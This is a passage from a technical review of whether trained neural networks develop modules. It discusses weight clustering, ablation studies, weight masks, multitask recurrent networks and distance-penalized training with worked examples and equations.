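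Talpir and Schneidman also suggest that cycles act as short-term memory. To rule out the simpler explanation that cycles merely help signals spread, they built networks without three-unit cycles in which each input could reach as many units as possible within three steps. These also did poorly. But a signal that arrives after one step and goes no further is lost before the end, so the control does not show that cycles would help as much if units could remember. The experiment also leaves open whether training would create cycles, since the wiring was fixed from the start. (Recurrent networks can have "dynamical motifs" too, but these are recurring patterns of activity, not of wiring.)

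Richer patterns are not necessarily easier to interpret. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compared small trained networks with networks that its authors built by hand. It used directed simplicial complexes, which are collections of ordered groups of linked units. One handcrafted network gave a complex of 22 groups for each of four sets of inputs, while a trained network with the same architecture gave between 24 and 220. The authors could explain the handcrafted networks' complexes from the networks' design, but they could not explain those of the trained networks, whose logic they did not know. For five of the eight sets of inputs to trained networks, the result also depended on how the authors corrected for multiple statistical tests.

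None of these four studies uses ablation to show that a motif serves a particular function. Researchers could remove connections that complete bifans in a pruned network, then compare the damage with that from removing equally strong connections that don't complete bifans, between units of similar degree. If removing the bifan connections consistently harmed a particular ability more, that would be evidence that bifans have an effect beyond those of their individual connections.

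## Feedforward networks trained with no pressure for modules

Researchers usually train a network on a single fixed goal, without penalizing its connections. Most of the networks that people want to understand are trained this way, so it matters whether they develop modules anyway. The early evidence comes mainly from image classifiers in which signals run only forward from layer to layer. These classifiers are tiny by current standards and their scores are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still disagree about how to measure their modularity.

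### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modularity in the weights alone. They treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection, and scored a division of the network into clusters by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters, $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its units' degrees, with each connection weighted by its strength. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leaves the cluster. In the two triangles joined by a single connection, each triangle's degrees sum to 7 and one connection leaves it. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, and the average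 share is 1/7. Unlike with Q, a low score means a modular network.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. Suppose every unit gets a number $x_i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$ and $d_i$ the degree of unit $i$. The ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i x_i^2}$$

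is small if strongly connected units have similar numbers. With 1 for every unit of one triangle and −1 for every unit of the other, it is 4/14, which is again 2/7. If the numbers can take any value, standard matrix methods quickly find the best ones (leaving aside the trivial solution in which they are all equal). To find twelve clusters, the program gives each unit twelve numbers of this kind and groups the units whose numbers are close together.

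Filan and colleagues built a null model by shuffling the weights within each layer, 50 times for each network. If a network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, its clusters come from how its weights are arranged, not just from having a few strong weights and many weak ones.

Their main networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. The table gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of the cluster, calculated from their n-cuts for twelve clusters:

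| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before pruning | 84% | 85% |
| Ordinary, after pruning | 74% | 77% |
| With dropout, after pruning | 70% | 77% |
| With L1 regularization, after pruning | 84% | 23% |

In the first three rows, every trained network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Even in the most clustered networks, about 70% of the connection strength leads out of the cluster, so these clusters barely fit the definition of a module. An earlier version of the work was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), but "clusterability" is a more cautious term than "modular."

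Dropout had a larger effect than ordinary training, possibly because, as Lange and colleagues found, it makes groups of units into near-copies of each other. Although L1 regularization is a connection cost, it left the pruned networks about as tangled as before training. The figure for their shuffled versions was very low, probably because L1 leaves only a few large weights, and scattering these at random breaks the network into nearly separate pieces. A working network, by contrast, has to keep its inputs connected to its outputs.

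The shuffling doesn't preserve each unit's degree, or number of connections. The same weakness made hubs a problem in the motif counts of Zahn and colleagues. Filan and colleagues partly dealt with this by shuffling only the weights that had survived pruning, which kept every unit's degree the same. The trained networks they checked were still more clustered than the shuffled versions.

The results depended on the type of network and on the number of clusters. Small convolutional networks, which scan a picture with sets of small filters, were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Six larger ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were only 1% to 7% lower. Later attempts to split pretrained networks into clusters have had poor results. When Filan and colleagues looked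 for two clusters instead of twelve in the digit networks and in similar ones trained on pictures of clothing, none of the 40 networks clustered significantly better than chance.

### Clusters without subtasks

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one picture. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour a separate part of the network for each half of the picture. In pruned networks trained on the adding task, the share of connection strength leaving the clusters was 6 percentage points lower than in the shuffled versions. In those trained on the naming task, it was only 1 point lower. With pictures of clothing, the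 difference between the two tasks nearly vanished.

Another of their experiments counts against the idea. They trained networks to memorise 3,000 pictures of random dots with random labels, a task with no subtasks. The networks trained without dropout all memorised the pictures, and all were more clustered than their shuffled versions, by about as much as the digit networks were. These networks trained for longer, so the comparison isn't exact. Networks given 60,000 random pictures, too many to memorise, showed no such clustering. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, even when the task has no subtasks.

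The effect may also depend on how modularity is measured. In a brief remark without numbers, the AI Safety Camp team noted in 2022 that, according to Filan, a rerun of these experiments with a different measure had found no more modularity than expected by chance. In the team's own networks, a measure based on weights and one based on derivatives (how much one unit's activity affects another's) could also give different results on whether a network was significantly modular.

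### Removing the clusters

Many of the same researchers then tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the units of classifiers into clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between units' activity. They switched off a cluster's units one layer at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they switched off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

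An unusually large number of clusters did more damage than most of the random groups. But the statistical test gives extra influence to extreme cases, so the typical cluster was not necessarily important. For example, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clusters found from the weights of the whole network passed the test, but on average they did only about half as much damage as random groups.

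Clustering may have sorted strong units from weak ones. Removing a cluster of very active units would do far more damage than removing a cluster of nearly idle ones. The experiment can't rule this out, because the random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in the strength of their units.

The clusters did not specialise in particular classes of picture. Removing a cluster usually harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group. This was true even in a large ImageNet classifier where removing a cluster did about 50% more damage overall than removing a random group.

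Hod and colleagues found better evidence of specialization when they searched for a picture that would excite a whole cluster at once. Such pictures generally excited clusters more strongly than random groups, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related features. This is least surprising for clusters based on correlated activity, because units that tend to be active together should be easy to excite together. The advantage was smaller and less consistent for clusters based on weights. They present their method as a way to screen for groups of units worth studying, since it does not identify what any group does.

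### One network, two adders

Two functions can also share units but use different weights, in which case no clustering of units would separate them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for modules among individual weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps or removes each one:

$$w_i'=b_i w_i,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\}$$

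Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training on one chosen subtask adjusts these chances, and a penalty lowers them for weights the subtask doesn't need. After training, the mask keeps every weight whose chance is above one half, which leaves a subnetwork that can do the subtask.

In one test, a network received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, dropping any hundreds (so 47 + 85 gives 32). Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. An engineer would build one adder and send both pairs through it. A feedforward network can't do two sums with the same units at once, so Csordás and colleagues made sharing possible by presenting one pair at a time and setting the other to zero. They then learned a mask for each sum, and also inverted each mask to remove only the weights it had kept.

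| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those kept for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those kept for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those kept for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those kept for c + d | 92% | 21% |

Removing the weights for a + b left c + d nearly unharmed, whereas it would have ruined c + d too if the two sums shared an adder. The network had therefore learned to add twice, in two almost separate sets of weights. The inverted masks, which remove these weights, are stronger evidence than the original masks, because learning a mask is a kind of training and could find a subnetwork that can add but that the full network doesn't rely on. Removing the weights shows that the network did rely on them. A recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, also learned two adders, although it could have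 reused the same adder for each pair in turn.

Csordás and colleagues then trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input that specified which one to perform. The operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in between. When only the weights used for addition were kept, the feedforward network tended to add even when the extra input specified multiplication. Networks specialise to some extent when the operations differ, but they do not reuse a module when the same operation occurs in two places. Whether a network uses the same weights for two operations depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what it has to compute.

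They attribute this to the routing that reuse requires. A network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same units in the same format, then send each result to the right output. Its weights would have to do this as well as the arithmetic, and learning the sum again is apparently easier with gradient descent. Spare capacity probably contributes too. When the researchers trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, it shared few weights between tasks until it had almost no free ones left.

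Masks also revealed specialization that Hod and colleagues had not found in clusters. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, removing the weights needed only for one class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The two results are compatible because the weights specific to a class may be spread over many clusters of units.

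Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) later showed in *Neural Sculpting* that a network's functions can be separate even when its wiring is not. In their simplest task, two outputs depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and two others only on inputs 3 and 4. They measured the strength of the link between an input and an output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the products. With one hidden layer, links between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the others. With two or three hidden layers there was no significant difference, although the networks had learned the task perfectly. Each test compared only a handful of links, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The effects of unrelated inputs on each output presumably cancelled out, as in the tangled matrices of Friedlander and colleagues.

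Patil and colleagues then removed units and connections step by step as long as accuracy held. This separated the wiring too, splitting 33 of 36 networks into two completely separate modules on a task with two handwritten digits. Like this pruning, a weight mask discards surplus connections, so the two adders might have been hard to see in the full wiring diagram.

### Faces and objects

The clearest case of functional modularity in an ordinary classifier comes from *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs et al., 2022). The human brain has regions that specialise in faces, and the study tested whether a network trained on both faces and objects would develop a similar specialisation. According to *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which used the same network, the network was trained to recognise 1,714 people and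 423 kinds of object, with all 2,137 categories in a single output list.

The network developed filters specific to faces, and removing them selectively impaired face recognition. The early stages were more general, and the division appeared towards the end. Co-author Nancy Kanwisher concludes in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like."

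That may be true of faces, but Dobs reports that networks trained on objects together with food or cars separated the two tasks less. The separation is also purely functional. Each layer's filters connect to all those of the next, and the ablation doesn't show that face filters connect mainly to each other.

Ablation matters here because a unit's responses alone can mislead us about whether training divided the work. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites studies that found units selective for faces or for numbers in untrained networks with random weights.

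Later work on other features has found a less clear division. In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, Tamura (2024) trained a network with parallel streams, and most copies came to process colour and shape in different streams. Removing the colour stream impaired recognition of animate things, while removing the shape stream impaired recognition of both animate and inanimate things.

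### What drives a unit and what it affects

Researchers who agree to study function still have to decide what makes two units' functions similar. Suppose units 1 and 2 in a digit classifier both respond to a slanted stroke, and unit 3 responds to a horizontal bar. Unit 1 raises the score for "1", while units 2 and 3 raise the score for "7". Unit 2 belongs with unit 1 if units are grouped by what they respond to, but with unit 3 if they are grouped by what they affect.

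Lange and colleagues compared upstream measures, which group units by how similarly they respond, with downstream measures, which group them by their effects on the output. The two kinds of measure rarely agreed on how to group the units of a trained network. They also disagreed in 500 networks with random weights, and training reduced the disagreement only slightly. The upstream measures came to agree with each other only through training, whereas much of the agreement among downstream measures existed beforehand. Training on digits therefore gave the networks more consistent groups of units with similar responses, but did little to match those groups to the units' effects on the output.

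Whether ordinary training seems to produce modules thus depends heavily on the measure, and above all on whether the researcher names the tasks in advance. Researchers who choose two tasks and look for the units or weights behind each often find them at least partly separate, and the same approach has since been applied to large language models. When researchers start from the wiring instead, they find weak clusters, which may appear even when the task has no parts. This complicates interpretability, because a researcher studying an unfamiliar network has its wiring but no list of its subtasks.

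## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

To study how one brain area can serve many purposes, neuroscientists often train a single recurrent neural network on many tasks. The tasks resemble those that monkeys do in the laboratory, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two signals is stronger. Because the experimenters know in advance which steps the tasks share, they can search for functional modules by looking for the units that perform each step. In most of these experiments, any two units can connect.

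### Holding a direction in memory

A recurrent network runs in time steps. At each step, its new activity depends on its inputs and on its own previous activity:

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1}=\phi\left(W\mathbf{h}_t+W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u}_t+\mathbf{b}\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ lists the activity of every unit at step $t$, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ lists the inputs. $W$ contains the weights of the connections between units, $W_{\text{in}}$ contains the weights from the inputs to the units, and $\mathbf{b}$ contains a constant for each unit. The activation function $\phi$ might replace negative numbers with zero. Another set of weights turns the activity into an output.

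MemoryPro is one of the tasks used in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024). A rule input identifies the task, and a fixation input stays at 1 until it is time to respond. The stimulus is a direction θ, which the network receives as sin θ and cos θ. For a direction of 90°, these inputs are 1 and 0 for a while, and then both are 0. After a delay, the fixation input drops to 0, and the network has to output 90°. The inputs no longer contain the direction at that point, so the network can answer only if its activity has preserved it. In a related task, MemoryAnti, the right answer is the opposite direction, 270°.

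The simplest memory is a single unit connected to itself. Suppose $\phi$ is the identity function and there is no input. With a weight of 1, an activity of 0.8 stays at 0.8 indefinitely. With a weight of 0.5, it halves at every step, and after ten steps about a thousandth of it is left.

### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and four colleagues trained a network of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks, mixed at random during training. To find out which units served which tasks, they introduced a score called task variance, $\text{TV}_i(A)$. This is the variance of unit $i$'s activity across the different stimuli of task $A$, with the noise switched off. A unit whose activity is the same for every stimulus scores zero, because it carries no information about the stimulus. They then divided each unit's scores by its highest score on any task:

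$$v_i(A)=\frac{\text{TV}_i(A)}{\max_B \text{TV}_i(B)}$$

A unit with a variance of 0.08 in one task, 0.04 in another and 0 in the rest gets a profile of 1, 0.5 and eighteen zeros. A much less active unit with the same proportions gets the same profile. A clustering program then grouped units with similar profiles and found about 15 groups.

The groups corresponded to processes that several tasks share, such as responding in the opposite direction. The best evidence comes from a pair of tasks in which the network receives two kinds of stimulus and must judge only the one specified by the rule. Silencing one group of units made the network fail when it had to judge the first kind but did not affect its performance on other tasks. Silencing another group did the same for the second kind, and silencing a third harmed performance on all the decision tasks.

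The wiring partly matched this division. Each of the two specialised groups excited itself, inhibited the other, and sent signals to the third group. But in a structural score that ignores the signs of the weights, the strong inhibition between the two groups would count against placing them in separate modules, just as strong excitation would.

Yang's team also trained 256 networks with different designs to see what the clusters depended on. Among the networks that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers the program allowed. The activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the networks whose function could rise without limit (ReLU or Softplus) had over five clusters. About 80% of those whose function levelled off (tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a version of tanh without negative values) had only two. An L1 penalty on the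 weights made much less difference, although a connection cost had a large effect on the evolved retina networks.

The clusters also weakened when a network learned its tasks one after another with a technique that protects the weights needed for earlier tasks. Many units then took part about equally in both tasks that used two kinds of stimulus. Neurons in the frontal cortex of monkeys trained on similar tasks were similarly mixed.

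### Dynamical motifs

The ablations did not explain why silencing a cluster harmed some tasks and spared others. Driscoll and colleagues studied the networks' activity patterns to find out. When its inputs are constant, a network can have fixed points, which are activity states that the update equation leaves unchanged. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby states move towards it.

In a network trained on MemoryPro, the activity first settles at a central fixed point. The stimulus then pushes it away in a way that depends on the stimulus's direction. When the stimulus ends, the activity moves to a ring of fixed points and stays where it arrives, so its position on the ring stores the direction. When the fixation input drops to 0, the ring rotates, and the stored direction appears in the output.

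The rotation works because the output is a weighted sum of the units' activity. Suppose two units have output weights 1 and −1. The states (1, 1) and (3, 3) both give an output of 0, so the network can store the difference between them without responding to it. If a rotation turns these states into (1, −1) and (3, −3), the outputs become 2 and 6.

Driscoll and colleagues call recurring patterns of this kind dynamical motifs, which include attractors, rotations and decision boundaries. A dynamical motif is a pattern of activity that may involve dozens of units and occurs only with certain inputs. The same connections can produce several dynamical motifs because changing the inputs moves the fixed points. Dynamical motifs are largely unrelated to network motifs such as the feed-forward loop, which researchers can count in a wiring diagram without running the network.

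Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks use the same motif by gradually blending the inputs of one task into those of the other and tracking the fixed points. In a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring of fixed points changed smoothly from one task to the other, so the two tasks shared it. A sudden jump is harder to interpret, because blending the inputs differently might have avoided it.

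The researchers then trained networks on 15 tasks and clustered the units by their task variance in each period of each task. Silencing a cluster associated with delayed responses reduced performance only on tasks that require a delayed response. In MemoryPro, silencing it barely moved the fixed points during the stimulus, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated far enough to affect the output. This links the cluster to one step of the computation, which is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy. However, the clusters match the motifs only approximately. The boundaries between clusters depended on an arbitrary threshold, and two of the six reported ablations silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

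A network can also reuse its motifs for a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on MemoryPro and one task with a delayed "anti" response, then taught them MemoryAnti by training only the weights from that task's rule input. In a network of 256 units, this changes 256 weights and leaves the 65,536 recurrent weights fixed. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks without earlier training on an "anti" task learned it slowly and unreliably.

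The networks of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, learned addition twice instead of sharing one adder. Spare capacity doesn't explain the difference, because networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs. A more likely reason is that the cognitive tasks all use the same inputs for stimuli and the same outputs for answers. Each pair of numbers in the adding task had its own inputs and outputs, so sharing an adder would have required extra routing.

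Driscoll and colleagues also have an explanation for the missing clusters in tanh networks. They found that the tasks were related in much the same way as in other networks, but the groups did not correspond to individual units. If activity cannot be negative, the most efficient way to keep two computations apart is to give them different units. A tanh network can separate them just as well using different combinations of the same units. Ablating its units one by one would then reveal no specialists, even though the computations were separate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yang's team also found few clusters with the version of tanh that has no negative values.

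### Clusters without connections

Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, placed the units of a network on a two-dimensional grid and allowed connections only up to a fixed distance. Training could adjust these connections but not add others. In the most extreme case the distance was zero, which left each of 625 units connected only to itself. These networks learned the 20 tasks faster than fully connected ones and performed equally well by the end of training.

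The units of a network trained on many cognitive tasks formed 12 specialised clusters when grouped by task variance. The network had no connections between units, so these clusters cannot be structural modules. Khona and colleagues traced them to the weights from the rule inputs, which were similar for tasks with common subtasks. Units with similar input weights will be active in the same tasks even if they are not connected to each other.

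The self-connections fell into two groups, one with weights near 0 and one with weights near 1. Removing the units with weights near 0 had no effect. Removing those with weights near 1 reduced performance to chance on every task except the two that need no memory. A unit with a weight of 1 adds each new input to what it already holds, and adding the rule input to the stimulus input is enough to solve the tasks. Fixing every self-connection at exactly 1 made the networks learn even faster.

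The clusters in Yang's networks are still real. Silencing them had specific effects, and in at least one network the groups excited and inhibited each other, though the profiles alone could not have revealed that wiring. Driscoll and colleagues found that untrained networks lacked the characteristic relations between tasks, so training creates these relations, but it can do so by changing the input weights.

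Khona and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 84 tasks by adding 64 to the original 20. In 24 of the new tasks, the correct direction shifts by an amount that depends on the length of the delay. In the other 40, the answer has to keep turning instead of staying still. Networks of unconnected units never exceeded 50% on this set, even with about six times as many units as the original tasks needed. The table compares networks of 2,500 units after 10,000 training steps:

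| Connections between units | Nonzero recurrent weights | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Only up to ten grid steps, fixed in advance | 792,000 | 81.5% |
| All allowed | 6,250,000 | 71% |
| All allowed, with the best L1 penalty tried | 687,000 | 73% |

Sparse random wiring did almost as well as local wiring, so most of the benefit probably comes from having few connections from the start, not from keeping them short. Faster learning is also no evidence that the wiring divides into modules. (A penalty on distance lets training choose which connections to keep, and Liu, Khona and colleagues, in *Growing Brains*, applied one to the original tasks.)

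### Why modules can vanish when the inputs change

Neuroscientists often look for modules by grouping units or brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, found such modules in networks trained to judge which of two noisy signals had the higher average. When the researchers cut the connections from one module to the output, accuracy fell to nearly zero when the first signal was higher and did not change when the second was higher. Cutting another module's connections to the output had the reverse effect.

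Random guesses would be right half the time, so an accuracy near zero means that the network almost always gave the other answer. The modules therefore carried the evidence for opposite answers, which is a weaker kind of specialisation than performing different subtasks.

The modules were already there before training, when all the weights were random. Tanner and colleagues traced them to asymmetries in the input weights: some units receive more from one input, and others receive more from another, or receive it with the opposite sign. They measured how similar two units' input weights are by the cosine of the angle between them:

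$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j}{|\mathbf{w}_i|\,|\mathbf{w}_j|}$$

When they fed random noise through the input weights alone, this number predicted the correlations between units almost perfectly (r = 0.99).

A small example shows why such modules depend on the inputs. Suppose half the units have weights of 1 and 0.1 from two inputs, the other half have 0.1 and 1, and no unit connects to any other. If the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, units in the same half have a correlation of 1 and units in different halves have a correlation of about 0.2, so the activity has two clear modules. With the same weights but the second input held constant, every unit's activity rises and falls with the first input, all the correlations are 1, and the two modules become one. The same happens, again with no change in the weights, if the inputs always change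 together.

In trained networks with connections between units, the correlation between how similar two units' input weights were and how similar their activity was fell to 0.51, so input weights explain only about a quarter of the variation in similarity of activity. In random networks, the modules were very different with and without input. Networks with the same input weights but different recurrent weights had fairly similar patterns of correlation (r = 0.47 on average).

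Recurrent connections still matter inside these groups. Tanner and colleagues divided the units of 100 trained networks by their input weights and removed the strongest positive connections within one group at a time. This weakened the network's response to the signal associated with that group and had little effect on its response to the other signal. The input weights had determined which group received each signal, and training had shaped the connections within that group to support the response to it.

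Liu and colleagues write that functional modularity can be "ephemerally dependent on the input." A researcher who finds modules in a network's activity should therefore check whether they still appear with a different set of inputs before treating them as parts of the network.

### Whether more tasks make the wiring modular

Task variance and correlations describe activity, but Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, measured the wiring by calculating Q from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. They trained networks of 16, 25, 32 and 64 units on different numbers of tasks from Yang's set. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks of 16 or 25 units, which had difficulty learning the tasks, but had no apparent relation to the number of tasks in networks of 32 or 64 units. The rise was clearest at 16 units, where networks trained on only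 three tasks had a much lower Q than the others.

Wu and Gu call the relation significant but give no effect size, and each of their averages comes from five runs. They also use raw Q without comparing it with the Q of shuffled weights. If learning more tasks makes a few weights much larger than the rest, Q could rise for the same reason it does in sparse networks. The effect also disappeared at 32 units, while Yang's functional clusters appeared in networks of 256, so having to fit many tasks into few units can't explain those clusters.

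In another experiment, Wu and Gu started with 84 unconnected units and added ten connections after every 500 batches of training until there were 800. These networks had a higher Q than networks with 800 connections from the start, whether the connections were random, favoured short distances or combined the two rules. Both kinds ended with the same number of connections, so that number does not explain the difference. But the oldest connections in a growing network train for much longer than the newest, which could raise Q by making the weights more unequal.

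*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026) compares recurrent networks trained on a single task, on many tasks at once, and on many tasks introduced one after another. Training on many tasks at once made networks more modular than training on a single task, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Introducing the tasks one by one produced the highest modularity, and these networks also performed better after selective pruning.

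Training on a single task can be enough to make a network's activity more modular. In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) trained 120 networks to recognise whether a stimulus had appeared five steps earlier. Modules in the correlations between units became more distinct as training went on and accuracy improved. Late in training, however, the more modular networks were less accurate, so the modules may not be what made the networks good at the task.

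The finding on tasks introduced one by one seems to conflict with Yang's result that sequential learning made units less specialised. Yang's networks used a technique that protects old weights, which may explain some of the difference. Specialisation also concerns which units are active in which tasks, whereas structural modularity concerns the weights between units. A network with strongly connected groups of units that each take part in many tasks would score high on structural modularity and low on specialisation, so both results could be correct.

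## Recurrent networks trained with a cost on distance

Networks trained on many cognitive tasks can develop functional clusters, but the units in a cluster need not be connected, and they can't be close together if units have no positions. In brains, many functions are localized. For example, object recognition relies on a particular visual pathway, and a few regions of the cortex initiate movement. In *Growing Brains* (2023), Liu and colleagues arranged a recurrent network's units on a grid and penalized long connections to see whether the network would develop anatomical modules, in which units with the same function are strongly connected and close together.

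### Why ordinary training leaves units in no particular order

Assigning positions to units has no effect by itself. Suppose two units in a trained network trade places, and each takes all its incoming and outgoing weights along. The network still computes exactly the same function. For any reordering of the units, described by a permutation matrix $P$, the weights change as follows:

$$W\to PWP^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{in}}\to PW_{\text{in}},\qquad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$$

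Here $W$ contains the weights between units, $W_{\text{in}}$ the weights from the inputs, and $W_{\text{out}}$ the weights to the outputs. If the units' constants are reordered too, the activity consists of the same numbers in a different order, and the output is unchanged. The sum of the absolute weights is also unchanged, so L1 regularization doesn't favour any order either.

The units of a 400-unit network can be arranged in 400! orders, or about 10⁸⁶⁸, and without a cost on distance they all have the same loss. If the starting weights have no spatial pattern, ordinary training is as likely to end in one order as in any other. A cost on distance removes nearly all of this freedom, because on a square grid only rotations and reflections leave every distance unchanged.

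### The penalty for a short and a long connection

Liu and colleagues placed 400 units on a 20 by 20 grid that fills a square with sides of length 1. They trained the network on Yang's 20 cognitive tasks with this loss:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\left(\sum_k|\theta_k|+A\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}|W_{ij}|\right)$$

The first term measures the errors in the network's answers. The first sum is ordinary L1 regularization, which covers every weight and constant $\theta_k$ in the network. The second sum covers only the connections between units, and multiplies each weight by the distance $D_{ij}$ between the units it connects. In the main experiment, $A$ was 1 and $\lambda$ was 0.00001. Distance is the number of steps along rows and columns, divided by 20. (The published formula divides by 400, but this is probably a misprint. It would keep all distances below 0.1, and Liu and colleagues report connections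 at a distance of 0.6.)

The penalty on a connection between two units is therefore $\lambda(1+D_{ij})|W_{ij}|$. For a connection with a weight of 0.5 between neighbours, the distance is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.525, times $\lambda$. For one of the same weight between opposite corners, 38 steps apart, the distance is 1.9 and the penalty is 0.5 × 2.9 = 1.45, times $\lambda$. At equal weight, the penalty on the longest possible connection is less than three times the penalty on the shortest. The penalty on the evolved retina networks was much steeper, because it grew with the square of the length.

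With the same weights, one direct connection across the grid has a much lower cost than a chain of short ones. A chain of 38 connections between neighbours, from corner to corner, covers the same distance but incurs the fixed part of the cost 38 times, for a total of about 20.

### Why units swap places

Gradient descent has trouble finding a good arrangement with this penalty alone. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) had addressed this problem in feedforward networks by letting units swap places during training. The combination of L1 regularization, a distance penalty and swapping is called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT).

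Gradient descent can get stuck using a distant unit when a closer one would lower the cost. Suppose a unit passes a signal from one member of a module to another through two connections with weights of 1, and it lies at a distance of 1 from both. Each connection costs 2 (leaving out $\lambda$), so the total is 4. An idle unit next to the two members could pass the same signal at a cost of 2.1. Gradient descent would have to shift the signal to the idle unit gradually, and halfway through, each unit would carry half of it. If the units multiply their input by a weight, carrying half the signal requires two weights of about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The total cost is then about 4.3, more than at the start. The cost rises even when the idle unit takes over only 1% of the signal, so gradient descent keeps using the distant unit.

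A swap does this in one step. The distant unit and the idle one trade places and keep all their weights, which shortens the connections without changing the network's outputs. Testing every possible order would take far too long, so the original method ranks the units in each layer by the total strength of their connections and considers only the highest-ranked ones. It swaps each of these with the unit in the same layer that lowers the cost most, if any swap helps. It does this every few hundred training steps.

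Swapping also keeps the set of positions fixed. If units could move freely and distance only added to the loss, they would probably all drift to the centre and avoid that penalty, as Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*.

### Functional clusters that are also spatial clusters

After training with BIMT, only about 100 of the 400 units were still important, meaning their activity varied noticeably with the stimulus in at least some tasks. These units were concentrated in the middle of the grid. Most strong connections were short, but a second, smaller peak occurred at a distance of about 0.6, or twelve steps. Liu and colleagues think these longer connections link different modules.

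They then grouped the units by task variance, as Yang's team had done, and coloured the grid by group. The groups formed visible patches under BIMT but were scattered with L1 regularization alone or no penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested this impression with two measures, which they compared with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the important units, because some units of the same cluster will be neighbours by chance. The first measure was the share of isolated units, which have no unit from their own functional cluster among their eight neighbours. If 100 units form ten equal clusters and fill a compact area, a random arrangement leaves only about 45% of the units in its interior isolated. The second measure was the average size of the clusters, which must mean the area they cover, since shuffling doesn't change the number of units in each.

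The BIMT network scored significantly lower than its shuffled versions on both measures, so its functional clusters were more compact than chance would explain. The networks trained with L1 regularization or no penalty scored within the range of their shuffled versions, as expected from the symmetry argument, because their training favored no order over another.

The loss rewards short connections, so the BIMT network was expected to have them. But the loss does not specify which units should have similar functions, so the link between position and function is a finding that the loss did not directly reward. This link also suggests that units with similar functions are connected to each other, because positions affect the loss only through the connections between units.

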